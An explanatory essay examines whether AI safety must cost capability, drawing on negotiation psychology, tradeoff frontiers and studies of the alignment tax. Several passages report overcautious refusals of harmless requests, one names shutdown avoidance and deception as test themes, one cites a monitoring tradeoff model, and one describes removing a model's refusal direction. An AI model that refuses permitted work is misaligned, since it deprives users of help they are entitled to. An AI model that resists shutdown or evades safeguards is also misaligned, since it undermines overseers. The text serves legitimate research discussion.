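# Fixed-Pie Assumptions in Arguments about AI Safety Tradeoffs

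## What a fixed-pie assumption is

A fixed-pie assumption is the premise, often unstated, that a total cannot change, so one use of it can gain only what another loses. In the same way, a bigger slice of pie for one guest means smaller slices for the rest. In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), people make this assumption whenever they reason that more safety must mean less capability. Depending on the argument, the total may be a model's performance, a research budget, the working hours of specialists, the chips in a data centre, or the attention of the public and its regulators.

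Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, and alignment is a large part of it. Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more. Compute is the computing power developers use to train, study and run AI models.

Some people think the conflict between safety and capability is mostly an illusion, while others think it is real and underrated. Much of their disagreement is about whether some total is fixed, and for how long, so it helps to state the assumption exactly.

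### Bargainers who see a fixed pie

The phrase "fixed pie" comes from research on negotiation. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) use "fixed-pie error" for the mistaken assumption that the other side's interests are directly opposed to one's own. Pietroni et al. (2008) trace the idea to work by Max Bazerman and a colleague in 1983 and to experiments that Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie published in 1990.

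In an invented example, a product team and a safety team at an AI company have to settle a launch date and the division of some test hardware. The date is worth 100 points to the product team and 20 to the safety team, and the hardware is worth the reverse. If they split both issues evenly, each team gets 60 points. If the product team picks the date and the safety team takes the hardware, each gets 100. Negotiators who assume that the other side ranks the issues exactly as they do can miss this gain because they won't look for the trade.

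Most people start out with roughly that assumption. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found in two studies that most negotiators expect the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Many discover otherwise, usually within the first few minutes, and those who find out early earn more than those who find out late. A substantial number never realize this, even when the two sides want the same thing. Bazerman (2003), in *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, describes a simulation of Thompson's with eight issues, two of which involved no conflict because both sides preferred the same outcome. Even so, 39 percent of the pairs failed to agree on the shared preference for at least one of the two. Some of those who did agree believed they had beaten the other side on that issue.

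Bazerman's Cold War example is the US congressman Floyd Spence, who reasoned that the Soviet Union would only accept an arms treaty that served its interests, and that such a treaty therefore "can't be in our best interest". In 1990 the psychologists Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked two groups of people to judge an arms reduction proposal. When the interviewer credited it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 56 percent thought it strongly favoured the Soviet Union. When the interviewer implied that it came from President Reagan, 27 percent thought it favoured the Soviet Union. Part of that gap may be reasonable, since who makes a proposal is some evidence of whom it suits, but 29 points is a large difference for attribution alone to make.

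Three studies in *The "Fixed" Pie Perception and Strategy in Dyadic versus Multiparty Negotiations* found that people who negotiated in larger groups had weaker fixed-pie perceptions than those who negotiated in pairs. Thompson and Hastie's results suggest that the error also fades as people get more information, so it looks more like a default assumption than a firm conviction.

### Grades, shirts and haircuts

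In *Zero-sum bias*, Meegan (2010) looked for the same habit where nobody is bargaining. Meegan uses the term for intuitively judging that one party's gain must be another's loss when it need not be. The participants were students at the University of Guelph in Canada, where the rules forbid grading on a curve, so one student's A takes nothing away from anyone else.

In the first experiment, 556 students saw a chart of the grades of the first 19 presenters in a class of 20 and predicted the grade of the last one. Half saw many high grades, and half saw an even spread. Students who saw many high grades tended to predict a lower grade than those who saw the even spread, even though many high grades mean the marking is probably generous and the last presenter is likely to do well too. Meegan's test statistics imply that 66 of the 278 students who saw many high grades predicted a D or an F, compared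 with 12 of the 278 who saw the even spread.

In a second experiment, with 308 students, the bias appeared in only one direction. A chart full of low grades did not lead students to predict a high one. In a third, with 368, Meegan reminded half of the students of the grading policy before they answered. Calculated the same way as before, the share predicting a D or an F was about 22 percent without the reminder and about 8 percent with it. The bias is real, but three quarters of the students in the condition most likely to produce it still predicted a C or better, and a one-paragraph reminder removed most of the effect. Meegan also concedes that the students' error was partly excusable, because real classes rarely produce a page of As.

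Voluntary trade ought to be an even clearer case of mutual gain, since people don't usually give up what they value more for what they value less. Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2018), in *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking*, gave people twelve short descriptions of exchanges, such as Sally paying Tony $30 for a shirt, and asked whether each party was better or worse off afterward. Of the 86 people whose answers they analysed, 88 percent judged at least one exchange to be zero-sum or worse. That figure exaggerates the effect, because one such judgment in twelve was enough to count. On average, participants judged fewer than one in four purchases of goods to be zero-sum or worse.

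*Win–Win Denial* (Johnson, Zhang and Keil, 2021), the longer version of the work, gives results for single items. For the shirt, 53.5 percent of participants thought both Sally and Tony gained, while 38.4 percent thought Tony gained and Sally lost. For a haircut, 60.5 percent thought both sides gained.

The error became less common when the story also said why the buyer had made the purchase, with the 88 percent falling to about 40 percent. An empty reason, "because she wanted the shirt", worked about as well as an informative one about a favourite singer. People seem to miss the mutual gain because they don't consider what the other party wanted.

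None of these experiments involved AI, and the fact that a bias is common does not prove that any particular argument is wrong. But the experiments do give a reason to check whether the total is fixed before accepting that more safety must mean less capability.

### Zero-sum games, opportunity cost and the lump of labour

Writers often run the fixed-pie assumption together with some older ideas that it resembles.

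In a zero-sum game, one player's gains always equal the other players' losses. *Zero sum mindset and its discontents* (2021) uses a tennis match to show how rarely real life fits this definition, since one player must lose but both get exercise. The paper also warns that tactics suited to a true zero-sum contest, such as aggression, do damage in a situation that only looks zero-sum.

A pie is fixed when the total amount of something can't change, whereas a game is zero-sum because of what the players want. Either can occur without the other. Everyone at a lab may want safe and capable models equally strongly, and so have no conflict of interest, but the lab still has a fixed number of chips this month. If two rival labs each care only about being ahead of the other, their contest is zero-sum even if both double their compute every year.

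Opportunity cost is harder to distinguish from a fixed-pie assumption, but it doesn't require a fixed total. Henderson's *Opportunity Cost* defines it as the value of the next-highest-valued alternative use of a resource. Someone who spends an evening at the cinema gives up the book they would otherwise have read. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) describes opportunity cost as the basic relationship between scarcity and choice, and it would disappear only if nothing that anyone values were scarce. A lab that hires a hundred people this year still has to decide what each of them will do, and every researcher it assigns to safety could have worked on something else. Pointing out that the pie is growing therefore doesn't rebut the claim that a choice has an opportunity cost, and that cost doesn't show that the pie is fixed.

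People make the opposite mistake too. Schubert, in *Positive sum-bias*, argues that the neglect of opportunity cost is an example of treating zero-sum situations as though everyone could gain. Giving to one charity looks like pure benefit until the donor remembers that the money can't go to another. Grade inflation is Schubert's other case. A higher mark helps one student and seems to hurt nobody, yet it slightly lowers the chances of every other student who competes for the same jobs. (Meegan's students were right that an A takes no other A away. An A may still take away some of the advantage of having one.)

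The lump-of-labour fallacy, the best-known fixed-pie error in economics, is the assumption that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that machines or immigrants must take jobs from those who have them. The St. Louis Fed's *Examining the "Lump of Labor" Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020) cites American farming as a counterexample. Farming's share of the workforce fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000 without any fall in total employment. New workers also spend what they earn, which creates demand for more work.

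That reply is about the long run, and the St. Louis Fed grants that some workers lose out along the way. Another reason for caution is that people can make the charge too freely. Walker, in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*, traces the phrase to an 1891 article by David Schloss on piece-work, and notes that Schloss explicitly separated it from the question of shorter working days. Later economists still used it against campaigners for shorter hours, who, Walker argues, had repeatedly denied believing in a fixed amount of work. Walker writes as an advocate for those campaigners, but the complaint has a clear parallel in AI. Someone who says that a certain safety measure will slow a lab down may have already considered growth and be making a claim about that particular measure at that lab.

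### The argument in four premises

"More safety means less capability" sounds like one claim. For it to hold in every case, four things must be true:

1. **Fixed total.** The total does not change over the period that matters.
2. **Single source.** A unit that goes to safety comes out of capability and nowhere else.
3. **No spillover.** Safety work yields nothing for capability.
4. **No feedback.** Today's split does not change tomorrow's total.

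Let S be the resources for safety, C the resources for capability and T the total. By the first two premises, S + C = T and T is constant, so adding a unit to S removes one from C. By the third, progress in capability, K, is an increasing function of C alone, K = f(C), so losing that unit lowers K. The fourth rules out any later change in T that might make up for the loss. Together, the four premises guarantee the conclusion. If any one is dropped, the conclusion no longer follows, though it may still be true in a particular case.

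If the total can grow, spending on both safety and capability can grow with it. Suppose the total rises from 100 to 120 while safety spending rises from 10 to 20. Capability spending then rises from 90 to 100, but it would have reached 110 without the extra safety spending. Whether safety "costs" capability anything here depends on whether the word means that capability gets less than before or less than it could have had. Growth that would have happened anyway rules out only the first kind of cost. To rule out the second, the safety work has to bring in resources of its own, as when a foundation funds safety research with money it would never have given to capability research.

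Even when the total is fixed, putting more into safety need not leave less for capability, because the extra resources can come from somewhere else. If a lab spends 10 units on safety, 80 on capability and 10 on marketing, it can move five units from marketing to safety and leave capability at 80. This is a question of crowding out, which happens when spending or attention on one thing reduces what goes to another. Crowding out can be partial. If half of each extra safety dollar comes from marketing and half from capability, capability spending falls by fifty cents. Crowding in is the reverse, as when a public grant for safety testing prompts a company to add its own money.

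Some formal models of AI competition are built on the single-source premise. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, by the blogger quevivasbien, summarises a model developed with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu in which rival developers split their spending between safety and performance, so that money for one comes at the expense of the other. The "tax", also known as the alignment tax, is the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one. The simplification suits a study of how the price of compute affects spending on safety, but it isn't evidence about where the money for safety comes from in a real company.

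**If safety work has spillovers**, progress in capability becomes K = f(C) + h(S), where h(S) is what safety work contributes to it. A spillover is a benefit or harm that work aimed at one goal has for another. Moving one unit from capability to safety changes K by roughly h′(S) − f′(C), which is what the extra safety work adds to capability minus what the lost capability work would have added. If h′ is zero, capability falls by the full f′. If h′ is positive but smaller than f′, capability still falls, but by less. Capability rises only when h′ exceeds f′, which is a much stronger claim than "safety research is useful for capability too", though people who make the weaker claim often want the stronger conclusion. The most common example of a helpful spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Spillovers can also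 be harmful. A filter that blocks dangerous requests may block some innocent ones, which makes h′ negative and reduces capability by more than the loss of resources alone would suggest.

Complements are an important special case, in which each of two inputs makes the other more valuable. The St. Louis Fed gives the example of construction, where cheaper immigrant labour presumably led to more building and so increased demand for electricians and project managers. In AI, a hospital may refuse to buy a diagnostic model until someone has shown that it is safe. Until then, extra safety work makes the model's capability worth more. Once the hospital is satisfied, further safety work doesn't increase sales. Two inputs can therefore be complements at one ratio and simply compete for resources at another.

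A loss now may be recovered later if today's split affects tomorrow's total. Walker's history cites the economist Sydney Chapman, who argued in 1909 that lengthening the working day beyond a certain point reduces output. The last hour adds something today, but the tired worker is slower tomorrow. A factory owner who counted only today's hours would see rest as a pure loss.

The same arithmetic applies to a lab. Suppose it has 100 units to divide each year and spends 15 of them on safety instead of 10 for two years. If next year's total stays at 100, capability gets 85 + 85 = 170 units over the two years instead of 180. If the safety work wins enough customers to raise next year's total to 110, capability gets 85 + 95 = 180. Above 110, both safety and capability get more than they would have otherwise. Between 100 and 110, capability still loses, but by less than 10 units. The total can also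 shrink, since a lab that launches late may lose customers and have less to divide next year.

Chapman also saw that an employer who shortened the day would pay for well-rested workers, whom another firm could then hire away with slightly higher wages. The employer could not count on keeping the gain, even though it was real. An AI lab that pays for safety research and publishes the results is in a similar position.

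### Share and level

Many disputes about whether safety is winning or losing come from confusing share, the fraction of a total that goes to a use, with level, the absolute amount. The share can fall while the level rises, and vice versa.

Take a lab that grows from 100 researchers to 200 while the safety share falls from 10 percent to 8.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 100 | 200 |
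| Safety share | 10% | 8% |
| Safety researchers | 10 | 16 |
| Other researchers | 90 | 184 |
| Others per safety researcher | 9 | 11.5 |

A critic can truthfully say that the lab has cut the share of its people who work on safety, even though the lab has 60 percent more of them. Since the lab doubled in size, the share could have fallen to 5 percent without the number of safety researchers dropping below the original ten.

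Which figure matters depends on the task. If the task is to solve a fixed set of problems, such as proving that a certain training method is sound, sixteen people are better than ten and the share doesn't matter. If the task grows with the rest of the lab, because every new model needs its own tests, the ratio matters, and it has worsened from 9 to 11.5. The lab has gained six safety researchers, but there is still an opportunity cost, because at the old share it would now have twenty instead of sixteen.

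### Moves on a tradeoff frontier

People argue about budgets, but also about outcomes, meaning how safe and how capable a given system turns out to be. Economists draw a curve for this called the tradeoff frontier, which is the set of outcomes where safety cannot rise without a loss of capability, given present knowledge and resources. On a chart with capability along the bottom and safety up the side, the frontier slopes down from left to right, and every system built so far sits on it or inside it.

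Porter (1996), in *What is Strategy?*, used a curve of this kind, the "productivity frontier", to explain how Japanese manufacturers had outperformed their Western rivals. Western managers believed that reducing defects raised costs, but Japanese factories offered both higher quality and lower cost. Other manufacturers that copied their methods, such as switching quickly between products, also improved on both. Porter argued that the supposed tradeoff between defects and cost was an illusion created by running factories badly. The firms had been inside the frontier, where moving towards it improves several things at once.

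A lab inside the frontier can likewise make a model safer without making it less capable. If engineers find a mistake in the training data that made the model both less accurate and more likely to give dangerous advice, correcting it improves both accuracy and safety.

Once a firm reaches the frontier, it can only move along the curve, giving up some of one good to get more of the other. Porter thought Japanese companies were getting into this position by the 1990s. While they were far from the frontier, it had seemed possible to win on both cost and quality indefinitely, but as the gap closed they had to choose between the two, which they had not learned to do. Similarly, an AI developer on the frontier that wants a more cautious model has to accept a less useful one.

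New knowledge pushes the whole frontier outward. Porter's examples were laptops and mobile phones, which changed what a sales force could do at a given cost. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes better AI safety techniques in the same terms. In its model, a developer will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and better techniques provide more safety for the same sacrifice. The model assumes that developers pick safety measures by how much safety they add for the usefulness lost, but the post stresses that developers may not. A developer that picks them for some other reason, such as how they look to the press, can end up inside the frontier, leaving unused some measures that would improve safety with little loss of usefulness.

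These moves are hard to tell apart from the outside. If a lab releases a model that is both safer and more capable than its last one, it may have stopped wasting an opportunity or it may have discovered something. Gains from fixing wasteful methods run out, so a lab that improved that way should expect to face the real tradeoff eventually, while discoveries may or may not continue.

An outward push doesn't determine how a developer balances safety and performance, either. *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, from the group Modeling Cooperation, describes a hypothetical breakthrough that makes many AI systems cheap to align. Everyone learns of it, yet some years later the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before. This can happen if companies use the whole gain to improve performance and leave safety unchanged. Porter found a similar pattern in commercial printing,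 where firms all bought the same better machinery and the benefit went to customers and suppliers. The profit margin of the industry leader, Donnelley, fell from over 7 percent in the 1980s to under 4.6 percent in 1995.

### When the total really is fixed

A fixed-pie assumption is sometimes correct. Bazerman gives the examples of athletic competitions, places on academic programmes, some corporate promotions, and negotiations in which price is the only issue. First place in a ranking of AI models is also a fixed pie.

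Compute over a short period is the clearest case in AI. A cluster of 1,000 chips provides 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the lab can't rent or receive more chips before the month ends, that total is fixed regardless of economic growth. Suppose the safety team has 72,000 of those hours and asks for 10,000 more. If the cluster is fully used, other users lose 10,000 hours. The other premises still need checking. If 5 percent of the machine time goes unused, the lab has 36,000 spare hours and can give the safety team 10,000 without displacing anyone. And if the only other user is the team that serves customers, the extra hours reduce this month's sales rather than capability research.

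Over a longer period, such as three years, the lab can buy more chips, so the first premise fails. Whether a claim is true can depend on the period it covers, and two people who disagree about "compute" may have different periods in mind.

Whether a pie is fixed therefore has to be tested before "fixed pie" can be used as a criticism. Meegan worried that if the bias became well known, people might start to dismiss accurate zero-sum judgments as errors. In Meegan's example, supporters of a trade agreement should argue that it will probably benefit both sides, because it isn't enough to point out that other agreements have. Similarly, someone who promises that a safety measure will cost a lab nothing needs to say which of the four premises fails in that lab's case, and whether it fails by enough to cover the cost.

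## The alignment tax and whether it must be positive

The alignment tax is the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, which can come as lost performance, money or time. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, and credits Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, with popularizing the term. In the conference talk *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) used it for the cost of insisting on systems aligned with human values.

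EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises two responses to the tax that Christiano distinguished. One is to pay it, by persuading developers to accept it or helping them coordinate so that they all do. The other is to reduce it, by advancing algorithms that are easy to align or making existing algorithms easier to align.

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system makes it useless. The entry places the likely answer between these extremes, which leaves out the possibility that the aligned system performs better (a negative alignment tax). It does list a post arguing for that possibility, "The case for a negative alignment tax", alongside "Safety-capabilities tradeoff dials are inevitable in AGI".

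### Three costs under one name

Jan Leike, then head of the safety team at OpenAI, described three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to make a pretrained model aligned enough to release. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had already drawn a similar distinction between performance, cost and date.

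These costs can change independently. Leike guessed that aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, had cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3, the model it started from. Most of that cost would have been about the same for a model ten times larger, so it would have been a smaller share of the budget. Meanwhile, the time from pretrained model to release had fallen from about nine months to about three because the team could reuse code and data.

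Leike suggested expressing the performance tax as a monetary cost. If an aligned model needs T percent more compute when answering questions to match its old performance, the tax is T percent. A model that has to write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100 percent. Leike put the tax at 40 percent for a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but a reader quoted in *Linkpost Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* pointed out that it should be 30. The model uses four units of compute on 10 percent of tasks and one unit on the other 90 percent, which totals 130 percent of the original compute. The measure also doesn't cover losses that extra compute can't recover, such as when a model refuses a harmless question on every attempt.

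Which tax matters most depends on what the system is for. A company in a competitive market may be unable to accept a weaker product. A lab that uses AI for internal alignment research can tolerate weaker performance, Leike argued, but delay still hurts if capabilities keep advancing in the meantime.

### A formula without a fixed sign

The performance tax has a simple formula, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write in this form:

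tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after)

The alignment tax is a model's score on tests of general ability before safety training minus its score afterward. A positive tax means the model lost ability. The tax can also be zero or negative, and its sign often depends on the choice of test.

Sun and colleagues' own results show this. They took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta that anyone can download, and fine-tuned it, training the finished model a little further on a small set of safety examples. Its scores changed as follows.

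| Test | Before | After | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.90 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22.90 | 24.58 | −1.68 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 71.07 | 70.00 | 1.07 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 67.28 | 57.12 | 10.16 |
| HHH (picking the more helpful, honest or harmless reply) | 86.61 | 87.89 | −1.28 |
| AdvGLUE (language tasks with misleading wording) | 46.30 | 41.92 | 4.38 |

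The tax is negative on GPQA but large and positive on IFEval. The average across all six tests is 2.3 points, but that figure depends on the choice of tests, and one of them, HHH, partly measures alignment. Meta had already given this model some alignment training, so the table shows the tax from one more round of it.

Whether the alignment tax is positive or negative can also depend on model size. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, aligned their models using only a prompt, a 4,600-word set of invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. On two coding tests, the prompt made small models worse but made the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), noticeably better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every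 model size, but the format of the questions affected scores much more.

Some definitions rule out a negative tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as safety training that "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance, which builds the fixed-pie assumption into the term. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) is more careful and counts a tax only when reasoning gets worse, but it then counts an improvement as zero instead of as a negative tax. If scores fall three points in one experiment and rise three in another, the average change is zero, but the average tax under this definition is 1.5 points.

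### Why the best safe system can't beat the best system

According to one argument, the alignment tax can never be negative, whatever the tests show, because a safety requirement rules out some systems, and ruling out options can't improve the best one.

Let X be the set of all systems a lab could build, S the subset that is safe enough, and f(x) the capability of system x. The claim is that the maximum of f over S is no greater than the maximum of f over X.

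1. Let s be the most capable system in S.
2. Since s is also in X, the most capable system in X is at least as capable as s.

The proof is sound. It also implies that a stricter safety standard can't lower the tax, because every system that meets the stricter standard also meets the looser one. But it doesn't establish how large the tax is, and the tax is zero if the most capable system overall is safe.

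The larger problem is that the proof compares two optima, and real training stops far short of either because labs run out of money, time or ideas. Suppose the best possible system would score 100 and the best safe one 95, so the tax between the optima is 5. If ordinary training produces a system that scores 70, and adding safety data raises the score to 74, the measured tax is −4. The theorem is still true, because the lab was inside the tradeoff frontier and moved closer to it.

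Askell and colleagues found that large models coded better with a safety prompt than without one. The prompted and unprompted models had the same parameters and differed only in the text placed before the question. The safety prompt can't be better for coding than the best possible opening text, but it could still improve on no prompt, because no prompt wasn't the best choice either.

Someone who believes in the tax can reply that a rival that cares only about capability can copy whatever helped and drop the rest. The fair baseline is then 74 or more, which makes the tax zero or positive again. This seems right, and it means that a safety-minded lab shouldn't count on a lasting lead from a negative tax. But on this account, safety work still made both labs' systems more capable. The rival also has to work out which part helped, and if that part is what makes the model safe, the rival's copy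 will be safer too.

The proof also holds only at a single point in time. New knowledge adds systems to both sets, so next year's best safe system may outperform this year's best system of any kind.

### What safety training has cost

Most of the early evidence was about models forgetting skills they already had. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, applied RLHF to a model with 3 billion parameters and tested its existing skills during training. As its answers earned a higher reward, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Its common sense first improved and then declined, so whether the tax on that skill was positive or negative depended on when training stopped.

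They then compared several remedies, including stopping early and penalising large changes to the model. Most reduced the forgetting but also the reward. The surprisingly crude method of averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF worked best. Averaging only the lowest third of the model's layers improved both the reward and the older skills.

A refined version of the method, which uses a different mix for each third of the model, also worked on Zephyr-7B-β, a larger model that other researchers had already aligned. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.10 to 9.32 percent, its reading score from 37.47 to 38.93 and its translation score from 36.55 to 37.23, and its common-sense score rose slightly. Because all four measures improved, Zephyr had evidently been inside the frontier. Lin and colleagues say the method reduces the tax but does not eliminate it.

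The alignment tax looked much higher in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three such models, each with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, using two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain has long chains of reasoning. The "harmful score" is the percentage of 1,000 new harmful questions to which the model gave a harmful answer.

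Safety training with DirectRefusal cut the harmful score of s1.1-32B, the main model tested, from 60.4 to 0.8, but it also lowered average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 63.40 to 32.49 percent. The ordinary model from which s1.1 was built scored 40.76 percent, so the safety training erased more than the whole gain from reasoning training. With SafeChain, accuracy fell only to 56.31 percent, but the harmful score was still 30.8.

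Huang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff seems unavoidable in this kind of pipeline, but their figures for all three models support this conclusion less well than their average for s1.1 does. The last column below divides the points lost on GPQA by the points removed from the harmful score, as a rough measure of the tradeoff.

| Model | Safety data | GPQA points lost | Harmful-score points removed | Price |
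|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 23.24 | 59.6 | 0.39 |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 7.07 | 29.6 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek32B | DirectRefusal | 15.16 | 44.4 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek32B | SafeChain | 1.01 | 8.6 | 0.12 |
| LIMO32B | DirectRefusal | 14.64 | 28.3 | 0.52 |
| LIMO32B | SafeChain | 8.08 | −1.0 | none |

If capability and safety traded at a fixed rate, these ratios of capability lost to safety gained would be about equal. Instead, the highest is more than four times the lowest, and LIMO32B lost eight points while becoming slightly more harmful. Some of the variation may come from diminishing returns, since the lowest ratio came with the smallest safety gain and SafeChain never brought a harmful score close to zero. Huang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek32B's loss was small because a closely related DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain data. Training on text that resembles a model's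 own output may disturb the model less.

There are two reasons not to treat the largest losses as what safety requires in general. DirectRefusal has the same brief reasoning in every example, so it may have taught the models to think less, which would hurt their performance on any hard problem. The harmful questions also vary in how harmful they are. One asks for "the f word in Spanish", and refusing to translate a swear word does little to make a model safer.

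### Ways to shrink it

Sun and colleagues tried to remove one cause of the loss. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that most quickly reduces its errors on the current examples, called the gradient. A step that reduces safety errors may also increase errors on other tasks, such as answering factual questions.

Their method uses a small set of ordinary examples to estimate the directions that matter for general ability, then removes the component along those directions from each safety step. If g is the safety gradient and u is a capability direction of length one, the corrected step follows g − (g·u)u. With g = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the step becomes (0, 4). A small enough step in this direction still improves safety but no longer affects the chosen ability. They prove that no other direction improves safety faster while leaving the chosen abilities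 unchanged.

On the six tests in the table above, the average tax on Llama fell from 2.3 points to 0.6, and the average of four safety tests stayed at about 80. For Qwen2.5-7B, a similar-sized model, the average tax fell from 3.3 points to 1.2 while average safety slipped from 85.4 to 83.1. (These averages come from the individual test results. The paper's headline "average gain" combines safety and capability, so it can't isolate the tax.)

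The improvement lowered the performance tax but raised the development tax, since training took 2 hours 56 minutes instead of 1 hour 49. Mixing in a large amount of general data took longer still. The method also protects only the abilities its users think to cover with reference examples. When Sun and colleagues used examples about helpfulness alone, Qwen's score on SimpleQA recovered only from 1.57 to 1.94, compared with 3.17 with examples about truthfulness.

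Other researchers have found different ways to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, such as keeping the parameters that matter most for reasoning frozen during safety training, or using safety examples with shorter reasoning.

Starting alignment training earlier, during pretraining, may also help. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using synthetic stories and articles in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations for about 1 percent of the text. They tested the models with two-option questions about matters such as deception and avoiding shutdown. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45 percent to 9 percent. On a second set of questions, for which they had written no matching documents, it fell from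 40 percent to 6 percent.

After the usual further training, the model with the text added throughout averaged 45 percent accuracy on seven capability tests, compared with 49 percent for the model without it. A model given the text only near the end of training averaged 47 percent. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax, but the effect varied widely between tests. Adding the text throughout training lowered scores by 11 points on each of two reasoning tests but did not lower the score on instruction following. Adding it late lowered the MMLU score by six points and slightly raised the score on maths problems.

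They also had no repeat runs to show how much scores vary by chance, because a single run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. This is a common weakness. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A two-point difference between single runs could easily be noise, but an 11-point difference is less likely to be.

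Tice and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the argument about optima. The creators of their ordinary training text had tuned it heavily on several of the same tests. Once someone has searched hard for the mix that maximises a score, almost any addition is likely to lower that score, even one unrelated to safety.

### The same training, different users

An average tax can also hide differences between users. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four large open models with versions of the same models that no longer refuse requests. They made these versions by removing from the parameters a single direction that controls refusal. They then asked both versions harmless questions that sounded dangerous, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Another AI model judged which answer was more helpful. The "safety cost" in each language is how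 often the version without refusals won.

Two equally good models would each win some of the time, so the gap between languages is more informative than the level in any one language. Speakers of other languages generally lost more helpfulness than English speakers. In many cases they also got less protection from harmful answers, a combination Yoon and colleagues call a double penalty. Chinese speakers got nearly the same protection as English speakers in most of the models but still lost more helpfulness. Qwen3-32B appeared to lose little helpfulness in some languages only because its safety training barely worked in them.

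Refusals accounted for most of the alignment tax on the hardest set of questions. On the other two sets, the aligned models refused barely more often than the altered ones but still lost many comparisons, mainly because their answers had less practical detail. Counting only refusals would have missed these losses. Because Yoon and colleagues chose questions that set off safety training, their results don't show what users lose on everyday requests.

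### A tradeoff in the training or in the tasks?

The strongest recent evidence for a tradeoff comes from agents, which are AI systems that take actions with software tools. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested agents on 144 simulated tasks. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin but doesn't give the new dose. In another, the user wants as much disk space freed as possible. Most of the requests are legitimate and shouldn't be refused. An AI judge gave each attempt separate scores for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3.

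Plaut collected attempts by 27 models and paired a better and a worse attempt at the same task. Plaut then trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which pushes a model towards the better attempt in each pair. Some were trained for safety, some for helpfulness, some for one and then the other, and some for both at once. Each model was trained on half of the tasks and tested on the other half.

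Across all the training runs, models became less helpful as they became safer. The relationship was close to linear, with an R² of 0.77. Training on both goals at once produced a result near the same line. Models trained for safety first and helpfulness second kept 84 percent of the safety gain, but models trained in the reverse order lost nearly all of the helpfulness gain.

The tasks themselves didn't require a tradeoff, although the results so far look like a fixed pie. Safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated (R² = 0.01) among the attempts that Plaut used as training data. Strong models do better than weak ones on both scores, however, which could mask a tradeoff among the best attempts. The agents' behaviour is better evidence, because an agent that looks up the missing information and then acts typically scores 3 on both. In the proof's terms, the best system overall on such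 a task is also a safe one, so the tax between optima is zero.

Some existing models also come close. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.49 for helpfulness and 2.62 for safety with one judge, and 2.66 and 2.28 with the other. Phi 4, the most helpful of Plaut's four models before training, scored 2.69 and 1.74 with the first judge, and 2.16 and 1.28 with the second. GPT-5 is therefore much safer according to both judges, and more helpful according to one. (The second judge was GPT-5 mini, which may favour a close relative.)

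If the tasks allow an agent to be both safe and helpful, the tradeoff probably comes from the training, and the joint training had a clear weakness. Plaut kept a pair of attempts only if one beat the other by at least 2 points on the average of its safety and helpfulness scores. Since the highest possible average is 3, the worse attempt had to average 1 or less. An agent that rushes ahead unsafely typically gets 3 for helpfulness and 0 or 1 for safety, an average of 1.5 or 2. One that refuses gets 0 and 3, which also averages 1.5. Neither could appear as the worse attempt, so joint training never directly taught the models that a careful solution is better than a reckless one or a refusal. Joint training also had far fewer examples, with 2,093 pairs for one judge compared with more than 10,000 for each single goal.

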